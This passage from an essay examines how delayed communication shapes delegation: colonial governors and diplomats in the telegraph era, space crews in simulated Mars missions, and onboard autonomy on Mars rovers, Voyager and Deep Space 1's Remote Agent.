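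Mastrorocco and Teso find evidence that supervision mattered too, though they accept that some of the growth in offices may have come from faster travel letting Washington help local clerks with difficult cases. Where travel time to Washington was shorter, managers and clerks kept their posts longer, and fewer officials shared a surname with a colleague, which is a rough sign of family hiring. After the Civil War, the government employed relatively few people born in the former Confederate states, presumably because it distrusted them. Cutting travel time by a little more than half raised their share of a county's federal staff by 14 percentage points, although it had made no difference before the war.

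Mastrorocco and Teso also found that faster travel brought tax offices to more counties but had no clear effect on offices of the Interior Department. They attribute the difference to public services being easier to check than tax assessments. But the Interior Department included the Land Office, whose frontier agents they describe as prone to fraud. Better supervision should have mattered there too, unless the location of public land determined where the offices were.

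A railway carries both letters and inspectors, so this study cannot show which mattered. The 2023 version also followed the spread of the telegraph between 1845 and 1852. Counties with more telegraph connections to Washington had more federal offices, more managers and lower staff turnover. But Mastrorocco and Teso could do little to rule out that telegraph companies went first to places that were already growing. The main text of the published version omits this test, so their best evidence is about travel rather than messages.

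### Messages and inspections in modern firms

Mastrorocco and Teso point out that their delegation result contradicts models in which everyone in an organisation shares the same aims. They cite *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014), by Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen. In such models, employees solve the problems they can and pass the rest up to a superior. Easier communication moves more decisions up to superiors, while easier access to information lets employees make more decisions themselves.

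Bloom and his colleagues found that, among American and European manufacturers, plant managers had more autonomy in firms whose software gave them better information about the business, and less in firms with internal data networks, which made it easier to consult headquarters. However, the firms chose their own technology, so some may have bought what suited the way they already ran their plants.

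Easier inspection seems to have a different effect. Mastrorocco and Teso cite work by Xavier Giroud (2013), who found that firms invested more in a plant when the journey from headquarters became shorter. They also cite an experiment in Kenyan public transport, in which owners expanded their businesses once they could monitor their drivers better. Both results suggest that owners commit more to operations they can check, although investment and growth are not the same as delegation.

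A telegraph cable to a colony, like a data network, sped up communication without shortening the journey. London could ask questions and send orders by cable, but anyone it sent to look around still had to go by ship.

### Did London pay its governors less after the telegraph?

Hill used the spread of telegraph cables to test whether London paid colonial governors extra to make them fear dismissal. If so, London should have been able to pay them less once a dismissal could reach them within days. Hill argues that when a colony got its cable had little to do with how its governor behaved, because ships laid the cables from one landing point to the next.

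Hill's data contain 2,581 salary observations from 1864 to 1910. After a colony was connected, its governor's pay fell by an average of £34 a year (standard error £30), or £20 (standard error £44) when Hill leaves out lower-ranking administrators. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, and Hill concludes that London did not rely on extra pay.

The estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about £93 to a rise of about £25. In the dismissal model, an employer who paid £500 extra over a ten-year career could save only £56 when the delay fell from a year to five weeks. That saving is well within Hill's interval. He can rule out a large fall in pay, but the model predicts one only if the extra pay was very high or careers were short. Salaries may also have been slow to change for reasons unrelated to discipline.

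Hill also finds the trading companies' other methods impractical or insufficient, and infers by elimination that London relied on settlers, through local self-rule, to watch its governors. He does not test this with the telegraph because he thinks the speed of messages would not affect how much control settlers had over a governor. But in his own model, faster messages should have made London more willing to give settlers that control. They let settlers complain to members of Parliament sooner, which embarrassed the Colonial Office and gave it more reason to let settlers restrain the governor themselves.

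The history fits Hill's explanation only for some colonies. Most colonies that gained responsible government did so before their cables arrived, so the telegraph cannot have prompted it. Hill reasonably attributes the timing to the growth of settler populations. But he notes that European residents of the Gold Coast, now Ghana, had little say over domestic policy before independence. If London neither paid extra for good behaviour nor gave settlers control, it must have restrained the governors of such colonies in some other way, or restrained them poorly.

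### The telegraph in India

The telegraph strengthened the British government in India before it strengthened London's control of that government. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Headrick, 2010) describes how the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, began to build lines between India's main cities in 1853. The following year, when India still had no line to Britain, he wrote that his government had exchanged messages between Calcutta and Bombay in less than a day instead of the month they would have taken before.

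In May 1857 Indian soldiers rebelled against British rule, and the rising spread across much of northern India. Headrick reports that the news took forty days to reach London, so it arrived in the second half of June 1857. Hill dates the end of the rising to June 1858, about a year later, and is therefore wrong to state that the British had effectively suppressed it by the time the news arrived. The government in London had time to influence most of the war, but officials in India had to decide on the first response alone. They coordinated their forces by telegraph, and one of them later said that the telegraph had "saved India".

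From 1865 a telegram could travel overland between London and India through the Ottoman Empire, but it took more than six days on average, and operators who knew little English often garbled it. A route through Russia and Persia took an average of 17 days. In 1870 a British company completed a line of undersea cables, which cut the time between London and Bombay to about six hours. By the end of the century, most telegrams arrived within one or two hours.

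Ministers thought that the telegraph gave them more control. In March 1879 a member of Parliament asked whether the government had told the authorities in India not to start a war with Burma without permission. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* records a minister's reply that the telegraph kept London "in easy communication" with the Indian government, which would take no important step without consent. This was optimistic, since only six months earlier the viceroy, Lord Lytton, had sent a mission towards Afghanistan although London wanted him to wait, and a war had followed. Lytton could have asked for permission and received an answer the same day.

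The telegraph also helped Indians to organise against British rule. Cables were too expensive to reserve for government use, so telegraph companies opened them to the public from the start, and the middle class could afford the rates within India. Headrick argues that the 1857 rising failed largely because it was confined to one region. But when the British announced the partition of Bengal in 1904, news of the protests and the boycott of British goods spread quickly to other provinces by post and telegraph. Mohandas Gandhi and the Indian National Congress later used the telegraph, railways and newspapers to run a national movement.

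Headrick concludes that the communications the British had built to hold India helped to end their rule. The lines that connected Calcutta to Bombay for the government also connected its opponents, so a faster link need not favour the centre. A telegraph is not necessary for independence, however, since the American colonists had managed a revolt with horses and sailing ships.

### Frere and half a cable to the Cape

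When Sir Bartle Frere went to war with the Zulu in January 1879, the Cape had no complete cable to London. Steamers carried messages to Madeira or to St Vincent, in the Cape Verde Islands, and telegraph operators sent them on from there. Hansard records statements to the House of Commons by the colonial secretary, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, from which the delay can be calculated.

| Message from Frere | Means | Sent | Reached London | Days |
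|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request for more troops | mail | 10 September 1878 | 5 October 1878 | 25 |
| Telegram before the war | ship, then cable | 5 November 1878 | 23 November 1878 | 18 |
| News of victory at Ulundi | ship, then cable | 8 July 1879 | 23 July 1879 | 15 |

The cable saved only seven to ten days because messages still travelled most of the route by sea. A telegram from London was useful only if it reached Madeira in time to catch a ship. Hicks Beach did not answer the telegram of 5 November, partly because he had just sent a despatch that dealt with the same matters, and no telegram could have caught an earlier ship.

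The delay made it easier for Frere to act alone, but he still had time to ask London before he started a war. An exchange by the fastest route took about five weeks, and more than eight weeks passed between his November telegram and the start of the fighting. He also knew what London wanted, since Hicks Beach had telegraphed on 5 October that there should still be "a good chance of avoiding war". According to the Herald, Disraeli's government was more concerned with eastern Europe and India, while Frere saw the Zulu kingdom as an obstacle to uniting southern Africa under British rule. In December he sent the Zulu king, Cetshwayo, an ultimatum to disband his army and accept a British resident.

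Local self-government did not stop Frere either. The Cape had had responsible government since 1872, but Laband's *The Direction of the Whole of the Forces Available* describes how Frere, as high commissioner, replaced its ministry with a more compliant one during a frontier war in 1878. Ministers could not easily restrain a governor who could replace them. This complicates Hill's argument, which uses Frere as its main example of a governor out of control.

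Whether a complete cable would have prevented the war depends on whether Frere would have used it to ask permission. Lytton's conduct in India suggests that Frere might not have. London could at least have ordered him to withdraw the ultimatum once it knew the terms. To go to war, he would then have had to disobey a direct order rather than act before one arrived.

### British envoys in Japan

Japan is a useful comparison because Britain kept an envoy there before and after the telegraph arrived. *The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century* (Nicholls, 2009) compares three of these envoys.

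Sir Rutherford Alcock, the first British envoy to Japan, waited months for instructions from London. Soon after he arrived in 1859, he gave himself the higher diplomatic rank that the American envoy held, because he thought the Japanese would take him more seriously. London confirmed the promotion. In 1863 the Chōshū clan fired on a foreign ship and effectively closed the Shimonoseki Strait to trade. Alcock organised an international fleet to destroy its guns. Lord Russell, the foreign secretary, learned of the plan in August 1864 and wrote to recall him, but the fleet attacked in September, before the letter arrived. After reading Alcock's account, Russell wrote again to approve what he had done, but Alcock had already left for home and spent the voyage believing he was in disgrace.

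His successor, Sir Harry Parkes, could use an undersea cable from 1871. In July 1875 he telegraphed that Russia and Japan might be about to attack Korea, and urged the navy to occupy Port Hamilton, a Korean harbour, at once. The Foreign Office asked its representatives in Berlin and St Petersburg, who had heard nothing to support him. It then ordered him to drop the plan. Nicholls thinks Parkes would probably have gone ahead if there had been no telegraph. In 1856, as acting consul in Canton, he had helped to start a war with China before London knew about the dispute. But in 1875 he asked first, which suggests the possibility of a quick answer had already changed what he thought he could do.

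Otherwise, the cable made little difference to Parkes. A single telegram could cost more than £10, the Treasury discouraged unnecessary ones, and senders compressed them until they were hard to understand. Few people in London knew enough about Japan to give him useful orders. Sir Ernest Satow, envoy from 1895 to 1900, used the telegraph constantly within Japan and even had a line to his lakeside cottage. But when he asked the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, what policy to follow, Salisbury told him to concentrate on trade. Satow received few other instructions.

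Close control came only around 1901, when the cable was thirty years old and Britain began to consider an alliance with Japan. Ministers and officials in London worked out the terms, while the envoy in Tokyo mainly delivered drafts. The cable had become cheaper, but more importantly, Japan now mattered enough for the cabinet to give it time. This fits Aghion and Tirole's argument that a busy superior leaves more to subordinates, except where the stakes are high. Hamill (2010), who examines the telegraph to India, argues that a new means of communication at first mainly increases contact between people who already correspond, and that new practices take longer to develop.

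Historians disagree about how far the telegraph reduced the independence of officials abroad. According to Nicholls, David Paull Nickles concluded in *Under the Wire* (2003) that the telegraph devastated diplomats' autonomy. In *The Invisible Weapon*, Headrick thought that high costs, garbled messages and independent-minded officials limited its effect at the edges of the empire. The Japanese evidence supports Nickles on the use of force, where a single veto was enough to prevent it, and Headrick on almost everything else.

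Salisbury also saw fast messages as a reason not to commit in advance. He opposed the alliance because it would oblige Britain to fight in certain circumstances. Its supporters said this would allow a quick reaction in a crisis. He answered that a crisis too sudden for the telegraph was unlikely, so Britain could wait and decide when the time came. A centre with slow messages has to write orders for situations it can only imagine, and Salisbury thought the telegraph had made this unnecessary. The cabinet overruled him, and Britain signed the alliance in January 1902.

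### What agents chose to report

An agent who cannot be sure of acting alone can still influence the centre's decisions, because the centre often has to base them on his reports. When London expressed the hope of avoiding war, Frere used his own reports as justification. He replied, in a despatch quoted in Hansard, that in the information he had sent over the past twelve months he could "find little ground for any such hope". A cable would have carried the same information sooner. Satow used a milder version of this power. Although Salisbury had told him to concentrate on trade, his despatches dealt mostly with politics and played down the commercial opportunities. He could not make an alliance himself, but he kept the argument for one before Salisbury, warning in private letters that Japan would turn to Russia if Britain did not take its side.

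The Foreign Office could refuse Parkes because it had other people to ask. In the Zulu case, too, London had more than one source. A speaker in a March 1879 debate, quoted in Hansard, said Frere had contradicted "the plainest evidence" about who was to blame for a land dispute. The Natal government had reported that Cetshwayo's messengers had come to ask for arbitration. As in the Persian empire, a second official who wrote home independently let the centre compare accounts, but ministers still had to notice the discrepancy and act on it in time.

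Commercial telegrams gave London another check. On 16 December 1878 a member of Parliament asked about the ultimatum because he had read of it that morning in a Reuters report. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach replied that he hoped matters were less serious than the report suggested. The following March, the *Daily Telegraph* published an official account of the defence of Rorke's Drift, a British post that the Zulu had attacked, before the War Office had received it. Hicks Beach supposed that the newspaper's correspondent had cabled it from Madeira as soon as the steamer arrived. Hansard records him admitting that the government's own telegrams from the Cape had not always been as full as he would have liked, and he had asked Frere to send more news.

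## Experiments with crews whose messages are delayed

Historians can study what happened when a telegraph line shortened a delay, but space agencies can create a delay by holding back messages between a crew and mission control, then compare the crew's work with and without it. Because the crew usually wants the mission to succeed as much as mission control does, these experiments come closer than any colony to showing the effect of slow messages when the agent and the centre have nearly the same aims.

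There have been fewer experiments with delayed messages than one might expect from the number of mock Mars missions. *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 experiments from two decades. Only 15 were relevant to spaceflight, varied the delay and reported its effects.

The most realistic setting is the International Space Station, where astronauts normally talk to the ground almost instantly. Kintz and Palinkas (2016), in *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station*, report that three astronauts and 18 ground staff carried out ten tasks, four of them with a delay. Most other studies use mock habitats on Earth. Rader, Reagan and colleagues (2015), in *Human-in-the-Loop Operations over Time Delay*, summarise results from NEEMO, NASA's missions in an undersea laboratory off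 Florida. NASA also runs two habitats in Houston. HERA holds crews for 45 days, according to *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress*, while CHAPEA simulates a year on Mars. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* describes Mars-500, in which six men from Russia, Europe and China lived in a mock spacecraft in Moscow from June 2010 to November 2011. *Progressive Adaptation in Physical Activity and Neuromuscular Performance during 520d Confinement* reports that they could communicate only by email and video message.

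The second CHAPEA crew left its habitat on 31 October 2026, with two weeks of debriefs to follow, according to Jspace News' *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends* (2026). In recordings in NASA's *CHAPEA 2* (2026), the crew describes its working life but does not compare its performance with that of a crew in normal contact.

| Study | Crew | Length | One-way delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
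| Space station | 3 | 10 tasks | none or 50 seconds | Kintz and Palinkas |
| NEEMO 14 | 6 | 14 days | none or 20 minutes | Rader and colleagues |
| NEEMO 16 | 6 | 12 days | 50 seconds; 5 and 10 minutes in emergency drills | Rader and colleagues |
| Mars-500 | 6 | 520 days | up to 20 minutes | *Progressive Adaptation* |
| CHAPEA 2 | 4 | 378 days | 13–22 minutes, plus a two-week blackout | NASA |

### Conversation under delay

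Suppose that a crew must ask mission control ten questions to find a fault, that each question depends on the previous answer, and that mission control replies immediately. With a delay of 50 seconds each way, the crew spends about 17 minutes waiting. With a delay of 20 minutes each way, it waits six hours and forty minutes. The crew could send all ten questions together and wait only forty minutes, but it would have to guess what to ask in the later questions without knowing the earlier answers.

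Delayed messages also cross. In a 2013 experiment that Karasinski and colleagues summarise, people talking over a delayed link spoke at the same time, and their remarks arrived out of order. A controller's "yes" might reach the crew just after the crew had asked something else. In another study, teams had to relay messages to a particular person. Four out of five messages arrived when there was no delay, but only one in five did when the delay was three minutes.

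Researchers and former HERA crew members told Karasinski and colleagues that crews adapt to longer delays by switching from voice to text, and that they word their messages more carefully, make them longer and send fewer of them over time. Nathan Jones, the medical officer of the first CHAPEA crew, told NASA that the crew had to decide which observations were worth reporting, partly because the link to Earth could carry only limited data. On the second mission, a birthday video from a crew member's family could block the link for several hours.

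These crews reported less because each report took time to write and send, and the answer often came too late to use. A centre can therefore lose information even when nobody wants to mislead it, unlike in Dessein's model, where the governor writes vague letters because he wants a different decision than the centre does.

### Task performance

Delay did little harm to work that a crew could plan in advance. The NEEMO 14 crew performed more than 340 exploration tasks. Communication was normal for half of the mission, and for the other half it had a 20-minute delay and was limited to two contacts a day. Rader and colleagues report little detectable difference between the halves in how many tasks the crew finished or how long the tasks took. Improvement with practice could have hidden some loss in whichever half came second, but a large loss would probably have shown.

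On NEEMO 16, the crew completed all its routine work with a 50-second delay, though sometimes less well. But in two simulated emergencies, with delays of five and ten minutes, communication between crew and ground largely broke down.

Work in which someone on Earth guides another person's hands is the most sensitive to delay. Earlier NEEMO missions showed that remote surgery fails once the delay exceeds about a second. Ultrasound scanning tolerates longer delays, and in a 2015 study an expert could still talk an untrained person through a simple scan with a delay of 2.5 seconds.

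Delay can also improve a decision by slowing it down. In a 2014 laboratory experiment, teams took significantly longer to repair simulated failures under delay, mainly when they communicated by voice. But Karasinski and colleagues note that teams without a delay may have made more incorrect repairs. *Organizing for Mars* (Lungeanu, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2023) describes three years of simulations in which four specialist teams designed a well for Mars. Participants with a delay of one or three minutes spent longer on their tasks. Those who spent longer tended to share more information, which predicted better results, but only when there was a delay.

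These results support the weak claim but also narrow it. Most of the NEEMO 14 crew's work needed no decision from the ground while it was under way, so a 20-minute delay did not force the crew to make every decision itself. The crew could follow a plan it had made earlier with mission control, much as the packet captains followed their orders.

### Mood

On the space station, astronauts and ground staff filled in a questionnaire after each task. They reported significantly lower well-being and poorer communication when messages were delayed. Participants also linked the delays to stress and frustration.

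The tasks may explain part of this. By Kintz and Palinkas's classification, two of the four delayed tasks were unfamiliar to the crew, compared with two of the six others, and unfamiliar work can be stressful even without a delay. The sample was also tiny, and the study did not use a standard stress scale because NASA's Astronaut Office doubted that astronauts would answer one willingly. But the study may also have missed some of the harm. One astronaut wanted a whole day under delay, to see what happens when a crew keeps falling further behind.

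Nick Kanas and his colleagues got a more positive result in 2011 from a 105-day simulation in Moscow, a pilot for Mars-500. The six crew members' mood and self-direction were higher in periods when they had a great deal of freedom to plan their own work than in periods when they had little. However, the extra freedom came with a communication delay, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

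The two findings are compatible if people dislike waiting for answers but like making their own decisions. The astronauts on the station had to wait, while the crew in Moscow also gained control of its schedule. HI-SEAS, a series of simulated Mars missions on a Hawaiian volcano, offers some support. On its fourth mission, six people spent a year in a dome. *Planetary extravehicular activity (EVA) risk mitigation strategies for long-duration space missions* reports that crew members who were more satisfied with their autonomy, competence and relationships tended to perform better and feel less stressed. This is only a correlation, and people who are coping well may be more satisfied with everything.

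For two weeks the second CHAPEA crew had no outside contact, to simulate the period when the Sun blocks signals between Earth and Mars. James Spicer, the flight engineer, said it had not been terrible, because the crew could set its own schedule. Ellen Ellis, the medical officer, found the habitat eerily quiet. Former HERA crew members and researchers told Karasinski and colleagues that delay reduced micromanagement and drew crews together, but that some people became severely lonely.

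### Relations with mission control

The crews clashed with mission control even though they had no material reason to resist it. The six men on Mars-500 reported conflicts with mission control about five times as often as conflicts with one another, and two of them accounted for most of the conflicts. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* describes a "detachment" in which an isolated and increasingly autonomous crew may come to resist mission control's recommendations.

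It is hard to know how much of this was due to delay. Mars-500 had no comparison crew that lived in the same conditions but had instant messages, and 17 months of confinement could sour relations by itself. A later study took place in the Moscow complex that hosts the SIRIUS missions, in which crews of six have spent up to a year in isolation. It found that delay had little effect on how united crew members felt with mission control. Their sense of unity may instead have declined as the mission went on, especially after the midpoint.

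Delay more clearly changed who made decisions. HERA crews ignored messages from mission control that were out of date or irrelevant to what they were doing. On NEEMO and HERA missions, controllers complained that delay made it harder to assert themselves with the crew. Ellis said that when the CHAPEA 2 crew had a question that could not wait, it chose a course of action and told mission control afterwards. She added that this was infrequent, because the crew could usually get clarification in advance.

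In Aghion and Tirole's terms, mission control kept formal authority while the crew gained real authority over some decisions. The crew did not have to rebel to gain it. A crew that ignores an outdated instruction may be doing what mission control would want if it knew the current situation. But controllers cannot always distinguish this from disobedience, and the Qing emperors had the same difficulty with officials who adapted imperial orders.

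A longer delay can make the centre calmer. In a field study of simulated Mars exploration, a support team of scientists advised a crew working outdoors. With a five-minute delay each way, the scientists felt they could still influence the work, and their decisions were "frantic". With ten minutes, they accepted that they could do less and became more measured. The drift example does not include this effect, because older news always makes central decisions worse in it. Another study from the same programme reported little or no difference between the two delays, so the finding may apply more to how the scientists felt than to what the crew achieved.

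### What mission planners changed

The simplest change was to replace conversation with writing. During five days of autonomous work on NEEMO 13, with a 20-minute delay, the crew and the ground exchanged daily reports instead of holding morning and evening conferences. Rader and colleagues recommend text for simple information, since video can distract people and make them read too much into tone of voice. Recorded videos were mostly useful for morale.

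Text still leaves people unsure which message answers which. Ute Fischer and Kathleen Mosier designed protocols for composing messages, to help both sides follow the threads of a conversation and the order in which messages were sent. A message might open with its topic and a number, and say which earlier message it answers. Mosier and Fischer (2023), in *Meeting the Challenge of Transmission Delay*, tested such protocols in a laboratory with 24 teams of three handling simulated system failures, and on NEEMO and HERA missions. Crew members trained in the protocols rated their exchanges with mission control about as highly on delayed days as on normal ones, while untrained members rated the delayed days considerably lower. These are the crews' own ratings, and people trained in a method may be inclined to think well of it.

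Other changes reduce the crew's need to ask the centre for help. In 2012 NASA tested software tools, displays and message protocols in a mock deep-space habitat, with scenarios that included equipment failures and medical emergencies. The tools reduced workload and made coordination easier. When the crew had them, delay lowered its workload, but delay raised the flight controllers' workload with or without the tools. Shifting work to the crew therefore did not relieve the centre, which still had to follow events it could no longer direct.

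Astronauts on the space station talk to a psychologist on Earth every week, which would be impossible in real time from Mars. *Psychological monitoring in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* argues that crews that far away will need automatic psychological monitoring on board. This would help a crew member who is struggling, but it would also give mission control a new way to watch the crew if the results were sent to Earth.

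The CHAPEA 2 crew invented some of its own methods. Its commander, Ross Elder, programmed a computer to read incoming messages aloud. During the blackout, the crew wrote procedures for reconnecting so that two weeks of stored data would not jam the link. It also stopped simulated spacewalks, except in an emergency, and let rubbish pile up in the airlock. With nobody to ask for help, the crew became more cautious, whereas Frere had used a slow connection to take a greater risk.

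There is less evidence on who in a crew should hold the powers that mission control gives up. A commander can decide quickly in an emergency, while a crew that plans together may find the plan easier to accept. Karasinski and colleagues list different team structures among the gaps in the research.

### Crews compared with settlers

NASA had to limit the danger in the space station study. Its managers chose a 50-second delay because it would not endanger the station, and they worried about tasks that could threaten lives. The delay applied to voice, text and video but not to data from the station's equipment, so controllers could still see a fault in real time, whereas equipment data from Mars would also be delayed. Kintz and Palinkas warn that less realistic simulations may understate the effects of delay, particularly in dangerous or complex situations.

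Volunteers in a habitat on Earth also know that help is close. On NEEMO 13, mission control could return to normal voice contact if the test of autonomy failed. Mars-500 had emergency procedures, which the crew never needed. A crew that would die if it made the wrong repair might follow mission control's advice more carefully, or might refuse to wait for it.

These experiments probably make relations between crews and mission control look smoother than they would be in a larger population, because the agencies chose healthy adults who wanted to take part and often trained them together. In NASA's *After a Year on Mars* (2024), the first CHAPEA crew spoke warmly of its support team, which it had worked with before the mission. Interviewees told Karasinski and colleagues that relationships formed before a mission reduce problems throughout it, but a settler born on Mars would have no such earlier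 relationship with the people in mission control.

The volunteers also knew when they would leave. Halfway through CHAPEA 2, Elder could say that 178 days remained. They were like a trading company's factors, who served a fixed contract and expected to go home, except that the volunteers had no private trade to give them a reason to disobey. None of them owned the habitat, raised children in it or elected anyone to run it, so a quarrel with mission control could not become a dispute over who had the right to govern.

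## Spacecraft and rovers that act between instructions

A Mars rover's only aims are the ones its operators wrote into its software. In the drift example, its bias, b, should therefore be close to zero, and the centre should delegate almost everything, however short the delay. Space agencies delegate much less, partly because software can misjudge situations its designers did not foresee, and partly because nobody can travel to Mars to repair a rover.

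### A rover's working day

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California runs two Mars rovers, Curiosity, which landed in 2012, and Perseverance, which landed in 2021. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) describes Curiosity's routine. The rover does most of its work by day, and late in the Martian afternoon one or two orbiters relay its pictures and measurements to Earth. On a good day these arrive in the Californian morning. During the Martian night, engineers check the rover's condition, scientists choose targets, and the team writes and reviews the next commands. The rover receives them the next morning and carries them out unsupervised.

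Suppose a wheel slips at noon and the rover stops. If new commands arrive at ten the next morning, the rover has waited about 22 hours. The signals' round trip takes only 6 to 44 minutes of that, at most about 3 per cent. In *Mars 2020*, Pyrzak, Abarca and colleagues (2020) give a five-hour planning timeline for Perseverance, and Kivrak, a student who took notes at its planning meetings, says a session takes about six. The rest is mostly waiting for an orbiter or for morning on Mars.

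The delay is often a day longer, because a Martian day, or sol, lasts about 40 minutes more than an Earth day. A team that always worked through the Martian night would have to start 40 minutes later each day. Curiosity's team did so for three months, then returned to normal hours because the schedule was exhausting. The rover's data now often arrive while the team is asleep, and the rover starts its next sol before new commands are ready. On these "restricted sols", planners avoid long drives, because scientists cannot choose the following sol's targets in a place they have not seen. Weekends and holidays cause the same problem.

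A longer delay thus leads the centre to restrict what its agent does, which is the opposite of the middle claim. The delay can also have causes unrelated to space. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that wildfires near JPL stopped Perseverance's operations for twelve days in January 2025.

### What Perseverance decides on board

Perseverance's self-driving software, AutoNav, uses pairs of camera images to map the ground ahead and steer around hazards. In this mode the rover averages about 93 metres an hour, so it would travel 9 to 68 metres in the time a signal takes to reach Earth and return. Stopping for instructions would be safer but very slow. A 400-metre drive with a stop every 10 metres would need 40 exchanges with Earth, which would take 4 to 29 hours in signal travel alone.

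Maimone and colleagues break down by mode the distance Perseverance had driven as of 11 December 2025. They do not list 0.7 per cent of that distance under any mode.

| Driving mode | What the rover does | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | steers around hazards it detects and areas that planners have marked as forbidden | 75.3% |
| Guarded | follows the path sent from Earth, but stops at an obstacle | 0.6% |
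| Unguarded | follows the path sent from Earth, whatever its cameras detect | 23.4% |

Maimone and colleagues also state that over 90 per cent of driving was autonomous. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) describes the 90 per cent as distance over which AutoNav assessed the terrain ahead. That probably includes drives in which the rover mapped the ground but followed a path sent from Earth, so 75 per cent is the better measure of how often it chose its own route. By 11 October 2026, Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres, more than any other vehicle on another world.

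The earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity used AutoNav for only about 5 per cent of their driving, although signals took just as long to reach them. Perseverance has a second processor, with extra hardware for analysing images, so it can drive and map at the same time. Curiosity's worn wheels also made its planners reluctant to let it drive itself onto ground they had not seen. The signal delay therefore explains why self-driving is useful, but how much each rover drove itself depended on what it could do safely.

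Planners still choose the destination and set the limits. When Perseverance landed, AutoNav could not climb slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on how a test rover performed in pure sand. This worked for about three years, until steeper and rockier ground ruled out self-driving for two months in the spring of 2024. Engineers later raised the limit after simulations suggested it was safe. Until they did, the rover had to follow it, whereas an official in Spanish America could have suspended an order that didn't suit local conditions.

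Planners sometimes relax a rule for a single drive. Perseverance measures how far it has moved by tracking features in its pictures, and it normally stops if this fails repeatedly. In late 2024 it stopped twice on ground with few features to track. The planners judged that the ground was firm and that the rover could free itself even if its wheels spun for 20 metres. For the next drive, they switched off the usual stopping rule and required one successful measurement every 20 metres, and the rover got across.

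Perseverance has since begun to correct its own estimate of where it is. On 2 February 2026 it compared pictures of its surroundings with a map made from orbit, which the team had sent two months earlier. The rover repeats the calculation because the processor that runs it has faulty memory, and accepts an answer only when two runs agree to within about 10 centimetres. That day the first run failed, but the next two agreed. Correcting its own position should eventually let the rover drive a kilometre or more on one set of commands.

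Other software chooses scientific targets. AEGIS, which Curiosity and Perseverance carry, searches images for rocks that match a description supplied by scientists, then points an instrument at the best match. It is most useful just after a drive, when nobody on Earth has yet seen the new location.

Perseverance's onboard scheduler can also rearrange the rover's activities when temperatures or battery levels are unexpected, or when an activity fails or finishes early (Waldram, 2025, *Rollout of the Simple Planner*). If a drive ends early, for example, the rover can start the next task without waiting for its scheduled time. The list of tasks still comes from Earth. For each task, people specify details including its priority, expected duration and power use, earliest and latest start times, and the other activities it depends on (JPL, 2025).

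### Language models in route planning

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove a total of about 460 metres along routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first such drives. Human planners usually set waypoints no more than about 100 metres apart, according to *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*. Engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* reports that the model then analysed images from orbit, joined segments of about 10 metres into a route, revised it for safety, and wrote the commands in the rover's own language.

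Decisions were still made on Earth, where the model ran, and the rover received a finished plan, as it would have from human planners. According to a news summary by Particle.news, engineers tested the route on a digital copy of the rover, changed it slightly before sending it, and cut route-planning time roughly in half.

On most days, saving an hour or two of planning would not get commands to the rover any sooner, because they would still wait for the Martian morning. It would save labour, which matters to a team that lost 25 people during the period Maimone and colleagues cover and could replace only 40 per cent of them. But if software could do all the planning in the few hours between the evening's data and the rover's waking, the team would have far fewer restricted sols, and many exchanges would be a whole sol shorter. Faster planning on Earth could therefore make central control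 more practical, as a telegraph line could.

### Fault protection and Voyager

On 18 November 2026, NASA's Voyager 1 probe reached a distance of one light-day, about 25.9 billion kilometres from Earth. A message now takes 24 hours to reach it, and the reply takes another 24. That round trip is at least 65 times as long as Perseverance's, yet Voyager 1 operates less autonomously. Its computers date from the 1970s, and it has no rocks to steer around. Most of what it can do alone is respond to faults.

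According to JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026), if the spacecraft's computers detect a problem, fault protection puts it in a stable configuration and pauses normal operations, which gives engineers time to diagnose the problem and act. In October 2026, antennas on Earth failed to detect Voyager 1's signal on two successive days. The signal returned on 20 October, before the team had sent any commands to fix the problem. Engineers found that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the backups had switched on, as programmed, but they had not yet established why the signal disappeared.

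The automatic response gives engineers time but does not repair the fault. In November 2023, a failed memory chip corrupted about 3 per cent of the memory in one of Voyager 1's computers, and the probe began sending unreadable data. Space Daily's *In late 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data from interstellar space* (2026) describes how engineers moved the affected code to undamaged memory. Readable data returned on 20 April 2024. An exchange of messages took about 45 hours, so the five months between the fault and the repair would have allowed some 80 exchanges, but the engineers spent most of that time working out what to send.

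Voyager 1 stopped sending data again in November 2026, although its radio signal still arrived. "It takes two days to diagnose anything", its project manager, Suzanne Dodd, said in *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026). NASA was still looking for the cause on 27 November, according to *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026).

### Remote Agent

NASA delegated much more in May 1999, when it gave a program called Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology. Operators normally send a spacecraft a detailed, timed list of commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals for a set period, such as photographing asteroids for navigation or running the engine. One part of the program turned the goals into a plan, another carried it out, and a third diagnosed failures.

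*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes a test in which engineers simulated a switch stuck in the on position, so that the program could not turn off the camera. The program then wrote a new plan that left the camera on. According to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, it would give up and wait for help from Earth if a problem was too serious. Controllers could also disable it with a single command.

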